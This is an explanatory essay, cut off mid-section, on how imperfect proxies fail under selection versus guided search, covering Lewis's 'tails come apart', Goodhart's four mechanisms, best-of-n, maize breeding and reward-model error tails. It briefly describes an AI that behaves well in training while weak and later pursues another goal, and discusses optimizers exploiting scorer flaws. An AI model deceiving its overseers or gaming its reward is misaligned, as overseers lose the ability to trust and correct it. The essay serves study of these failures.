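# Selecting from a fixed population versus optimizing to create new extreme points

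## What does it mean that the tails come apart?

"The tails come apart" means that when two quantities correlate imperfectly, the individual who ranks first on one usually does not rank first on the other. The tails are the far ends of a distribution, where the tallest people and the highest test scores lie. A predictor can therefore rank ordinary cases well and still put the wrong candidate first.

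This matters wherever people choose using a measurable proxy, U, for the true value they care about, V. An employer who wants capable staff looks at test results, and a donor who wants to save lives looks at published estimates of what each charity achieves. Writers on AI safety often cite this regularity to explain why a system trained on an imperfect score may go wrong. Strictly, though, it describes selection, in which someone picks the highest-scoring candidate from a set that was produced without using the score. Much of machine learning is instead guided search, which uses the score to decide which candidates to make next. Whether the statistics of selection still apply to guided search depends on what they assume.

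### Lewis's examples and his explanation

The name comes from Gregory Lewis's (2014) essay *Why the tails come apart*, which starts with basketball. NBA players average about 6'7", so height helps, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the league. Elite tennis players serve fast, but the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best of their time. The highest earners tend to be very clever, perhaps three or four standard deviations above the mean, but their wealth is much further above the mean than that.

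One explanation is that too much of something helpful can hurt performance. Extreme height might make a player less agile, and a player who practices only the serve might neglect the rest of the game. Lewis thought such hidden trade-offs were common, but that the pattern was too widespread for every case to involve one. His own explanation doesn't require a trade-off. Even if more height always helps, the tallest player will probably not be the best.

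He began with a scatter plot of two correlated quantities. The points form a rough ellipse, narrow if the correlation is strong and nearly round if it is weak. The ellipse's rightmost point, where the first quantity peaks, is somewhat lower than its highest point, where the second peaks. With enough data to fill in the ellipse near both extremes, the two maxima belong to different individuals.

Lewis used a toy model to explain why the tails separate, which the picture doesn't quite show. Suppose wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are equally important, independent of each other and normally distributed. If only ten people are at +4 standard deviations in intelligence, we would not expect any of them to also reach +2 in conscientiousness. At +3 there might be 500 people, and about eleven of them should pass +2 in conscientiousness. Their totals would be above 5,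 compared with 4 for a typical member of the cleverer group. The richest of the ten should have a total of around 5.5, and the richest of the 500 around 6.0. The cleverer group is richer on average, but the larger group has more chances to include someone exceptionally conscientious.

Lewis also gave a geometric version. Write each variable as a vector with one coordinate per individual, measured from the mean. The correlation r between the variables is then the cosine of the angle between the vectors. To predict the outcome from the factor, move along the factor's vector and multiply by that cosine. An angle of sixty degrees has a cosine of 0.5, so a person at +4 on the factor should be at about +2 on the outcome. The gap widens in proportion to the distance travelled. (Lewis called the cosine "R-square", but his figures fit r itself. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance,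 not the half that he mentioned.)

### The normal model

The cosine rule leads directly to a formula for selection. Take n independent candidates, each with a score U and a true value V, and standardize both so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If U and V are jointly normal with correlation r, then V splits into two parts:

V = r·U + √(1 − r²)·E

Here E is a standard normal variable independent of U, and it stands for everything about the true value that the score misses. Picking the candidate with the highest U raises the first part and leaves E at zero on average. Write e(n) for the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. Then:

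expected true value of the top scorer = r·e(n)

The n true values are also normal draws, so the highest of them has an expected value of e(n). Choosing by the proxy therefore gives, on average, a fraction r of the true value we would get by choosing the best candidate.

Statisticians and animal breeders already know this. In *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, Pham (2020) credits H. A. David and Janos Galambos with the general result, which covers a candidate of any rank, not just the first. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the formula for AI agents that must choose among candidate programs before running them. They identify it with the breeder's equation of quantitative genetics, in which the response to selection is intensity times accuracy times spread.

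A correlation of 0.8 makes a convenient example, and it describes a good proxy. Lee and colleagues' conversion implies that a judge with this correlation picks the better of two random candidates just under 80% of the time. If the score is simply the true value plus independent noise, a formula in *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) puts the spread of the noise at three quarters of the spread of the true value. With r = 0.8 the model gives these averages, in standard deviations above the mean:

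| Candidates | True value of the top scorer | True value of the best candidate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.89 | 4.86 | 0.97 |

The shortfall grows with the number of candidates, which is what people mean when they say the tails come apart. The expected true value of the top scorer, shown in the second column, also grows, because e(n) rises with n and r is positive. Someone who screens a million candidates with this proxy does much better than someone who screens a thousand, but falls further short of the best available candidate.

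The values in the table change slowly as n increases because e(n) grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer approximation, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, for samples of up to a hundred million. It matches the table to within about 0.01. Because growth is so slow, adding candidates is a poor substitute for using a better proxy. In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge with a correlation of about 0.35 needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge with a correlation of about 0.8 does with eight.

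These are averages, and the true value of a single top scorer can fall below them. With a thousand candidates and r = 0.8, that value has a standard deviation of about 0.66 around its mean of 2.59. For any correlation below 1, the chance that the top scorer is also the best candidate shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows. Lewis sensibly concluded that some lower-ranked charity is probably better than the one ranked first, but nobody knows which, so the first-ranked charity remains the best bet.

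Overrating the winner and picking the wrong winner are separate faults in a proxy. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured both in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They took eight configurations of one language model, which differed in the randomness of its answers, the examples in the prompt and the use of step-by-step reasoning, and repeatedly picked the one that scored highest on a small sample of exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with eight questions drawn separately for each configuration, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average, but the chosen configuration was only 2.5 points less accurate than the best. The winner's score was therefore a bad forecast of its accuracy, though the choice was still decent. When all eight configurations answered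 the same 64 questions, the two figures dropped to 3.1 and 0.4.

In sport and chess, the top tails of junior and adult performance contain mostly different people. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached the international top in their fields. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals had not done so as juniors. Nearly 90% of the people in the two groups combined belong to only one, and the figure is about the same for the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten.

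Early performance still has some predictive value. Güllich and colleagues also report that, among young and sub-elite performers, better early performance generally goes with better later performance. The normal model is consistent with both findings. At a correlation of 0.5, only about 13% of the people in the top hundredth on one measure are in the top hundredth on the other, so about 93% of the people in the two groups combined are in only one of them.

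Güllich and colleagues also claim that peak performance correlates negatively with early performance across the highest adult levels, which the model does not support so easily. They look for new theories of how excellence develops. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* offers a simpler explanation, based on simulations and longitudinal data from chess and athletics: predictors can weaken or reverse among elite performers purely because researchers have filtered the sample on success. Similarly, in Lewis's toy model, intelligence and conscientiousness are independent in the population but appear to trade off among people rich enough to pass some high bar, because the less intelligent must have been more conscientious to get there. A negative correlation inside a selected group is therefore weak evidence that more of the predictor does harm.

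### What the model assumes, and Garrabrant's four kinds

The expected true value is guaranteed never to fall only under certain conditions. The candidates must exist before anyone looks at their scores, and the scoring must not influence what they are like. (Sports academies don't fully meet this condition, since they pick promising children and then train them harder.) The candidates must also not react to being measured. A single relationship between U and V must hold over the whole range, so that the slope found among ordinary candidates also applies to the one in a million. The guarantee also relies on normality, and it can fail if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal or exponential curve.

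*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) classifies the ways proxies fail, and its classification fits these conditions well. It is named after Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. Garrabrant argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms.

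Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall in the table. If the proxy equals the true value plus noise, a candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lot of favourable noise, so its true value is predictably lower than its score. Garrabrant classed the tails observation as regressional, alongside regression to the mean and the winner's curse (the tendency of the winning bid or estimate to be too high). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later gave "tails come apart" as another name for this kind. Garrabrant called it "by far the most benign" of the four kinds and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not identical. He advised someone who faces none of the other kinds to keep choosing the option with the highest score. If that person also wants an unbiased forecast of the option's true value,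 a second proxy with independent errors will provide it.

Lewis's toy model differs slightly from Garrabrant's, in which the score includes noise that isn't part of the true value. In Lewis's model, the true value includes conscientiousness, which the score leaves out. Under joint normality, the formula r·e(n) holds for both. Outside the model, the difference can matter a good deal, because optimization might use up or destroy an ingredient that the score leaves out, which isn't true of random noise.

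Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy directly and the change does not affect the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and starts practising basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant add a case in which the initial model is correct. An engineer uses measured wind speeds to place windmills, and the windmills then slow the wind. The first condition fails here because the candidate did not exist independently of the attempt to raise its score. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem goes away when one samples cases in which the proxy happens to be high, instead of intervening to make it high. This test nearly matches the distinction between selection and guided search.

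In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal holds in the range people have observed but changes somewhere beyond it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Someone extrapolating from ordinary basketball players would have predicted that he'd be a star. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In one, the observers fitted too simple a curve, which was accurate enough in the middle of the range but wrong at the ends. In the other, the process itself changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in any wind stronger than its design allows.

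Garrabrant's mathematical example of the extremal kind involves no intervention. It starts with two correlated normal variables, U and V, and discards every point outside a large circle around the centre. The correlation inside the circle looks unchanged. If we draw more and more points and keep the one with the highest U, V at first improves along with U, as in the table. With enough draws, however, the chosen point lies close to the extreme right edge of the circle, where V is only average, because the boundary now determines the outcome instead of the correlation. Selecting from existing candidates can therefore also fail, but it is safe when the relationship continues to hold as far out as the selection reaches.

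In the adversarial kind, an agent with its own goal adapts to the score. For example, aspiring NBA players might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they say may be a legend, in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. For AI, Garrabrant had in mind a system that does what people want during training, while it lacks the power to do otherwise, and then pursues another goal. These cases violate the condition that candidates don't react to the score, so a correlation measured beforehand describes how candidates behaved before they reacted.

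So "Goodhart's law" covers four mechanisms. The normal model's reassuring result holds for one of them but may not hold for the other three. An argument that starts from tall basketball players and concludes that an optimizer is dangerous has usually switched from one mechanism to another, and each switch needs its own evidence.

### Moral concepts and extreme futures

*The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Scott Alexander, 2018), the best-known extension of Lewis's essay, moves from comparing existing cases to creating new extreme ones, and Alexander noticed this. The essay starts with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning. Nobody doubts that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than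 a prisoner in chronic pain. "Happiness" works as a single word because its ingredients usually go together, but it becomes ambiguous where they separate. Alexander then makes the same argument about morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules agree that one should give to charity and not rob the poor, because they all formed their principles on the same ordinary cases. If each had unlimited power to rearrange the world, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone singing hymns inside giant gemstone cubes.

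Alexander doubted that the metaphor still fitted here. People with the strongest grip have strong arms, even if not the strongest, whereas the believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable. He suggested instead a map of railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then part for opposite ends of the region. He was right to doubt the metaphor. In the normal model, a candidate that is extreme on one measure is on average well above the mean on the other, by r times as many standard deviations. Nothing guarantees this for futures that nobody has observed and that someone would have to build, and we cannot infer it from a correlation among everyday moral judgments.

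### Terms for language models

Many of the relevant measurements come from language models. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so we can treat it as a distribution and sample from it. The base model is the language model before anyone optimizes it against the score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human preferences between outputs to predict which ones people will prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy U, and the output's actual quality by the developers' standards is the true value V.

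The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-n, which samples n outputs from the language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the language model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The altered model then produces new outputs to be scored, and the cycle repeats many times.

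To compare the two methods, researchers need a common measure of how far each has moved from the base model, and they mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it rises as the new one concentrates on outputs that used to be rare.

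For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank all the outputs of the base model by score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given output. A single random sample is equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. If no two outputs tie, the divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which comes to:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

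Ties make the true divergence smaller than the formula's value. If a model always gives the same answer, for example, drawing more samples doesn't change its output distribution, so the divergence is zero. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, though not always the exact value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and uses it to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning under a fixed limit on the divergence.

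The bound is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 12.8 nats for n = 1,000,000. So in the normal model with r = 0.8, raising the top scorer's expected true value from 2.59 to 3.89 takes moving about 6.9 nats further from the base model.

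## How does picking the best candidate differ from making a new one?

A baker who wants a better cake could use selection by baking a thousand published recipes, asking a panel to score them, and keeping the winner. With guided search, the baker could instead start with one recipe, change the amount of sugar, bake it again, keep the change if the score goes up, and continue this way for months.

Selection chooses among published recipes, which would be the same if the panel had never met, while guided search produces altered recipes, most of which exist only because an earlier version scored well. In selection, the baker uses the score once, to rank the cakes on the table, whereas in guided search it helps decide what to bake next. The winner among the published recipes can't be sweeter than the sweetest of them, but a baker who keeps adding sugar will soon make a cake sweeter than any published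 recipe.

These differences usually go together, though they don't have to. Best-of-n sampling can produce a sentence nobody has written before, but it is still selection because the score doesn't affect what the language model writes. Conversely, when a shopper uses each product's rating to decide which to try next from a fixed catalogue, the ratings guide the search but can't produce a new product.

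Picking the best of n draws can make any kind of candidate at most n times as common as it was, which limits how far picking can move from the original distribution. If a single draw produces some kind of candidate with probability p, then n draws include at least one of that kind with probability at most n·p, and the winner can be of that kind only if at least one was drawn. This limit doesn't apply to guided search, which stops drawing from the original distribution after its first step.

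### Subsets and offspring

George Price, a population geneticist, defined selection in a way that covers both picking an existing candidate and making a new one. In his definition, published in 1995, selection turns one set of things into a corresponding set, in which the amount of each thing depends non-randomly on some property it has. The members of the second set may be survivors from the first, or copies or descendants of its members. Price called the process subset selection when they are survivors. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) applies Price's definition to firms and institutions, and uses the name "generative selection" for the Darwinian case, in which the offspring are new entities.

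Hodgson and Knudsen give the example of a wolverine hunting reindeer. Suppose four reindeer can run at 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres per second, and the wolverine catches the slowest. The average speed rises from 11.5 to 12, but no reindeer has become faster. After the wolverine catches the slowest twice more, one reindeer remains and the average is 13, which is as high as it can go. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that each round of subset selection uses up variation, so the process must stop unless there is another source of variation.

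If the surviving reindeer breed, each calf inherits a new mixture of its parents' genes, so a few may run faster than 13 metres per second. The wolverine then hunts a herd with a new range of speeds, and this process can repeat indefinitely.

Price also gave an equation for the change in a population's average:

w̄·ΔX = Cov(w, x) + E(w·Δx)

In this equation, x is an individual's speed, w is the number of survivors or offspring it contributes to the next set, and w̄ is the average of w. ΔX is the change in average speed, and Δx is the difference in speed between an individual and what it contributes. *Price's equation made clear* describes the first term as selection, meaning changes in how common things are, and the second as transmission, which covers everything else. In the wolverine's first kill, dividing the covariance of 0.375 by a w̄ of 0.75 gives the rise of 0.5. The second term is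 zero because the survivors run as fast as they did before.

The equation tracks averages, so it can hide the difference between culling and breeding. If offspring vary evenly around their parents, the second term is zero for breeding too, and one round of breeding moves the average as much as one round of culling. The results differ in later rounds because breeding replaces the variation that selection removed, and some of the new offspring exceed the old maximum.

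Neither kind of selection has to improve anything. As Hodgson and Knudsen note, a wolverine could just as well kill the fastest reindeer, and a dictator could close the most efficient firms.

### What Demski means by selection

Writers on AI safety more often use the distinction from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), but its terms are easy to misread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski asked what kind of space this was.

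In what Demski calls a selection process, the algorithm can construct a possibility, get feedback on how good it is, and then construct another. Only the final output matters. A control process gets a single path. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course using its sensors, but it can't fly the same mission a thousand times and keep the best flight, so any comparison with other flights is hypothetical.

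Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a candidate and accepts the improvements, along with some changes for the worse, though fewer over time. He also counts gradient descent and natural selection. All three use the score to construct new candidates, so they are guided search. In Demski's category, only a filter merely picks, by accepting some items and rejecting others. He describes it as the most basic kind of selection and a weak one, since it allows only one iteration. The formula r·e(n) applies to that filter under the normal model, but it doesn't necessarily apply to everything else Demski calls selection.

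| Process | In Price's scheme | In Demski's scheme | Does the score shape later candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring from a pile of applications | Subset selection | Selection (a filter) | No |
| Best-of-n | Subset selection | Selection (a filter) | No |
| Breeding animals or plants | Generative selection | Selection | Yes |
| Simulated annealing | Closest to generative selection | Selection | Yes |
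| Missile guidance | Neither | Control | There is only one flight |

Demski called the two categories conceptual clusters and couldn't find a formal definition that fitted all his cases. One possibility was that selection processes get perfect feedback, but the feedback in modern gradient descent is noisy. Another was that in selection, earlier choices don't affect how good later ones are. That is also true of a gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, which Demski considered a control problem because every pull costs real money. His closest attempt was that only the end result matters in selection, whereas each outcome along the way matters in control. Evolution was his counterexample because it runs live, with no separate final output, yet he considered it selection.

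Many systems combine the two. A chess program has one game to win, so every move matters, but it chooses each move by searching through many positions. A good search algorithm also contains something like a controller, because it has to decide which candidate to evaluate next and each evaluation takes computing time. A guided search uses the score to make that decision, which a plain filter doesn't make at all.

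### Raising the score without raising the value

Guided search can also raise a score in ways that aren't available when picking from a fixed population. Suppose a pupil's test mark, U, depends on their knowledge, V, and some noise, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 under the normal model. If we pick a pupil whose mark is 3 standard deviations above average, we should expect their knowledge to be 2.4 standard deviations above average. If we instead change a random pupil's recorded mark to 3 standard deviations above average, we should expect their knowledge to be average.

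Garrabrant calls this failure causal Goodhart in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. A correlation describes what usually accompanies a high score when the usual causes produce it, but an intervention can replace those causes. An example is eating caviar to become rich.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where someone might intervene. One is the metric itself, as with the altered record. Another is a link between the goal and the metric. For example, a pupil's knowledge affects the answers on the page, which affect the mark. A teacher who dictates the answers raises the mark and breaks its connection with knowledge.

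The remaining possibility is to change a shared cause, which can have a good result. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores correlate partly because both reward general test-taking skill. Suppose each score is that skill plus independent noise, and skill and noise have equal variance, so the correlation is 0.5. A teacher who trains every pupil to the highest level of skill raises the average on both tests. But the pupils' scores now differ only by noise, so the correlation falls to zero and one test can no longer be used to choose who will do well on the other.

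An intervention can therefore succeed if it acts through something that affects the goal. A pupil who raises a mark by studying, for example, has learned something. But a guided search algorithm that receives only the mark gets the same feedback from studying and from copying, so it will favour whichever raises the mark faster.

In 2017 Garrabrant couldn't think of a good example of causal errors in AI, and considered them easy to avoid there. His example of a safe case was choosing among finished algorithms by their results on test inputs, since being chosen doesn't change how an algorithm performs. This reasoning is right for picking, but it doesn't apply to a process that keeps modifying an algorithm in response to those results, as reinforcement learning does.

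### A proxy with a correlation of 0.9975

Guided search can fail even when raising the score really does act on the true value. Let the proxy u be a standard normal variable in the population, and let the true value be

v = u − 0.05u²

We can think of u as the sweetness of a recipe and v as how much people enjoy the cake. In this example, only sweetness affects enjoyment, there is no noise, and nobody games the score.

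The correlation between u and v is very high, about 0.9975. Because u is a standard normal variable, u² has a variance of 2 and is uncorrelated with u. The covariance of u and v is therefore 1, and the variance of v is 1 + 0.05²·2 = 1.005, which gives a correlation of 1/√1.005.

True value v rises with the score u up to u = 10, so the candidate with the highest score is also the best as long as none lies beyond 10. That holds for any pool we could realistically collect. Picking from a larger pool gives better cakes. The best of 1,000 random candidates has an average u of 3.24 and an average v of about 2.7, and for the best of a million the averages are 4.86 and about 3.7.

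v peaks at 5 when u = 10, then falls to 0 at u = 20 and −40 at u = 40. Random draws exceed u = 10 only about once in 10²³ tries, so someone who only picks from the population will in practice never reach the range where v falls. A machine drawing a billion candidates a second would need around four million years to find one candidate in that range.

A hill-climber is a simple algorithm that starts from an average candidate and repeatedly moves to a higher-scoring one nearby. In this example, it makes 1,000 variants of its current candidate each round, with u spread around the current value with a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the variant with the highest u. The first round is the same as picking the best of 1,000 from the population. Every later round starts from the previous winner and adds another 3.24 to u on average.

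| Rounds | Candidates scored | Average u | Average v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 19.4 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 38.9 | −36.8 |

After three rounds, the hill-climber has a better candidate than someone who picks from a million. Guided search would be better in every respect if it stopped there, but u keeps rising by the same amount each round, and the score doesn't show when v has peaked. Someone who scored the same 12,000 candidates in a single pass would end with a u of about 3.9 and a v of about 3.1.

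We couldn't have predicted this failure from the correlation, even if we knew it exactly. If we change the minus sign to a plus, so that v = u + 0.05u², the correlation is still 0.9975, but at u = 40 the true value is 120 instead of −40. The example proves that true value can be disastrously low outside the starting population even when the correlation within it is nearly perfect. It doesn't prove that guided search usually goes wrong, since true value might bend upwards or not bend at all.

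The baker might have missed the curve beforehand by fitting a straight line to ordinary recipes. The squared term takes only 0.05 from a value of 1 at u = 1, but it cancels the value entirely at u = 20. Manheim and Garrabrant call the error from using such an over-simple curve model insufficiency.

Without noise, a careful plot would reveal the bend. But suppose each measurement of enjoyment has an error with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 recipes, the standard error of the estimated coefficient on u² is about 0.07, so a true coefficient of −0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. With 1,000 recipes, the standard error is about 0.022, enough to suggest a bend, and with 10,000 it is about 0.007, enough to confirm one. More data from the ordinary range can therefore fix this mistake, but a smaller term, say in u⁴, could remain undetected and dominate at more extreme values of u.

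Under Yudkowsky's measure, a value of u above 10 is a tiny target because random draws rarely hit it, yet the hill-climber gets there after roughly three thousand evaluations. The figure of 10²³ reflects how rare the outcome is in the population and is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach. Demski made a similar point in a comment on a later post by David Manheim, writing that the measure still basically made sense but that the underlying model of optimization as random search did not.

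### A century of maize breeding

Maize breeders have shifted a trait by forty standard deviations. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding maize for the chemical composition of its kernels, with separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. According to *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908), the breeders started with 163 ears of a local variety, Burr's White, and analysed each one. Oil made up 3.84% to 6.02% of the kernel, averaging 4.70%.

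The method relied on Hopkins's earlier findings that kernels from the same ear have much the same composition and that different ears vary widely. A chemist could therefore analyse a few rows of kernels and leave the rest of the ear for planting. For the high-oil line, the breeders planted the 24 ears richest in oil, each in its own row, on a plot isolated from other maize. They analysed ears from the harvest, planted the richest, and did the same the next year.

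The breeders selected mildly each year, usually keeping about one ear in five, and most recently 12 out of 60 (Dudley, 2007, *From Means to QTL*). Even so, after ten generations the average oil content was 7.37%, higher than the richest of the original 163 ears. At generation 100 it was 22.4%. By 2005, after 106 generations of selection for high oil, the breeders had not found a limit.

Dudley reports that after 61 generations the oil content of the high-oil and low-oil lines differed by 14.06 percentage points, 34 times the original standard deviation among ears. That standard deviation was therefore about 0.41 points, so an oil content of 22.4% is about 43 standard deviations above the original average. The lines had also passed the values found in any unselected strain of maize.

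Picking alone would have achieved very little by comparison. At 60 ears a year, a hundred generations of breeding involve analysing roughly 6,000 ears. Under the normal model, the richest of 6,000 ears of Burr's White analysed in 1896 would probably have contained about 6.2% oil, and the richest of a million about 6.7%.

The low-oil line reached a different kind of limit. According to Macmillan's *How far can artificial selection be taken?*, its oil content fell so close to zero that researchers could no longer measure it accurately, and they stopped selecting. The limit exists because a kernel cannot contain less than zero oil. Researchers could not have learned from the original spread among ears where breeding had to stop in either direction.

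Recombination explains much of the high-oil line's increase in oil. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contribute to the difference between the two oil lines, and that none accounts for more than 2% of it. Dudley puts the frequency of the high-oil versions of the genes in Burr's White at 20% to 25%. The original field therefore contained most of the gene versions a very oily plant needs, but they were scattered among many plants.

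A simplified calculation shows how scattered the high-oil versions of genes are among plants. Suppose 50 genes affect oil content equally, each plant has two copies of every gene, and a quarter of all copies are the high-oil version. The average plant then has 25 high-oil copies out of 100. The chance that a random plant has all 100 is about one in 10⁶⁰, so searching the field for such a plant is hopeless.

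Breeding assembles such a plant gradually. When a plant forms pollen or eggs, it reshuffles the gene copies it received from its two parents. Two plants with 35 high-oil copies each, many of them in different genes, will have some offspring with more than 35. The breeder plants the oiliest ears, so the high-oil versions become more common in the field and the next reshuffling starts from a higher average. Once 90% of copies are the high-oil version, an ordinary plant has 90 of them. In the original field, fewer than one plant in 10⁴⁰ would have had that many.

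With 50 genes of equal effect, however, even the perfect plant would be only about 17 standard deviations above the original average. The real line went more than twice as far, so its gains must have come from more genes, rarer versions of them, or something besides reshuffling genes with fixed effects. One possibility Dudley considers is that a gene's effect depends on which others are present, so that a gene with no influence in the original plants starts to matter as the rest of the genome changes. In support, Dudley notes that crosses between the high-oil and low-oil lines contain less oil than the midpoint of their parents. New mutations may also have contributed. The geneticist Bruce Walsh considered them necessary to explain the results, whereas Dudley thought them probably less important but could not rule them out.

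*Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* notes that the lines kept improving for over 100 cycles without any fresh seed from outside. Selection had not used up the variation inside them either. When the breeders began choosing the least oily ears from part of the high-oil line after 48 generations, that part's oil content went back down.

Breeding can also raise oil content much faster. *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* describes Beijing High Oil, a Chinese population that breeders created from 12 inbred lines. Its oil content rose from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles, or about 0.6 percentage points per cycle, compared with less than 0.2 in Illinois.

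The maize breeders wanted more oil, measured it directly and got it, so their oil gains are not an example of Goodhart's law, although other parts of the kernel changed too. The problem would arise if oil were a proxy for some other quality of the kernel. If that quality followed the formula for v, with u as oil content in original standard deviations, it would have correlated almost perfectly with oil across the 163 ears from 1896 and improved steadily for the first ten generations. It would then have peaked at about 8.8% oil, returned to its starting level at about 13%, and been far below that level by generation 100.

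Breeders would probably have noticed, because each round took a year and they examined every harvest. Smith reports that after the early years they also weighed the crop from each row, took seed only from the most productive rows, and then analysed the ears for oil, even when this meant accepting a somewhat lower oil content. A hill-climber that receives only u has no second measurement to check, and it can finish its twelve rounds before anyone has tasted a cake.

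## Can picking alone go badly wrong?

Picking can fail badly, even though it only returns candidates that the original process produced. In the cake example, picking from a million recipes was safe because ordinary recipes almost never reached the range where the score was misleading. But a score can also be far too high for a few candidates inside the ordinary range, and a large enough sample will include one of them, which will then be picked.

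### One flawed output in ten thousand

Suppose the quality of a language model's outputs follows a standard normal distribution. The score measures quality exactly, except that one output in 10,000 gets top marks whatever its quality, perhaps because it contains a phrase that the scorer overrates. Best-of-n returns one of these flawed outputs whenever its sample of n contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the best output in the sample, which has expected quality e(n). Flawed outputs have an average quality of 0, so the expected quality of the pick is e(n)·0.9999ⁿ.

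| Samples | Chance of picking a flawed output | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

Expected quality peaks at about 900 samples. By 100,000 samples, it is no better than that of a single random output. If the flawed outputs averaged three standard deviations below the mean in quality, expected quality would be about −0.5 at 10,000 samples and would approach −3 as the number of samples grew.

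The correlation between score and quality doesn't reveal the problem. If top marks means six standard deviations above the mean, the correlation is 0.998, about the same as in the cake example, where picking was safe. Spot checks don't help much either. Someone who examined 1,000 random outputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no flawed ones, and would need to examine about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

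Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. Let u be the fraction of outputs that score below a given output, and let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at that rank. If we pick the highest-scoring of n outputs, its expected true value is the average of Q(u) under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 64, nearly half of that density lies in the top hundredth of ranks. Taking more samples can therefore lower the expected true value only if Q decreases somewhere. If two scoring functions differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their picks differ in expected true value by at most n·δ times the range of possible true values. A fault in the top ten-thousandth therefore has little effect on the expected true value until n approaches 10,000, so results from a pool of one size cannot guarantee that picking from a larger pool is safe.

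### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Most scores have some error on every output, and the shape of the error's distribution matters a great deal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They study how the average of V among outputs with U above a threshold t changes as t rises. Best-of-n with a large n is similar, because the winner will almost certainly have a very high score. We assume for now that V and X are independent.

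Suppose the true value V and the error X are both standard normal, and an output scores 10. Its true value and error might both be 5, or its true value might be 0 and its error 10. The first combination is about e²⁵, or 70 billion, times as likely, because the normal density falls so fast that one value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. This is regressional Goodhart, and true value still rises with the score.

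Suppose X instead has a heavy tail and follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density eventually falls only as 1/x⁴. An error of 10 is then only about 14 times rarer than an error of 5, whereas a true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0. A true value of 0 with an error of 10 is therefore about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. This ratio grows at higher thresholds, and a high score provides less and less information about V.

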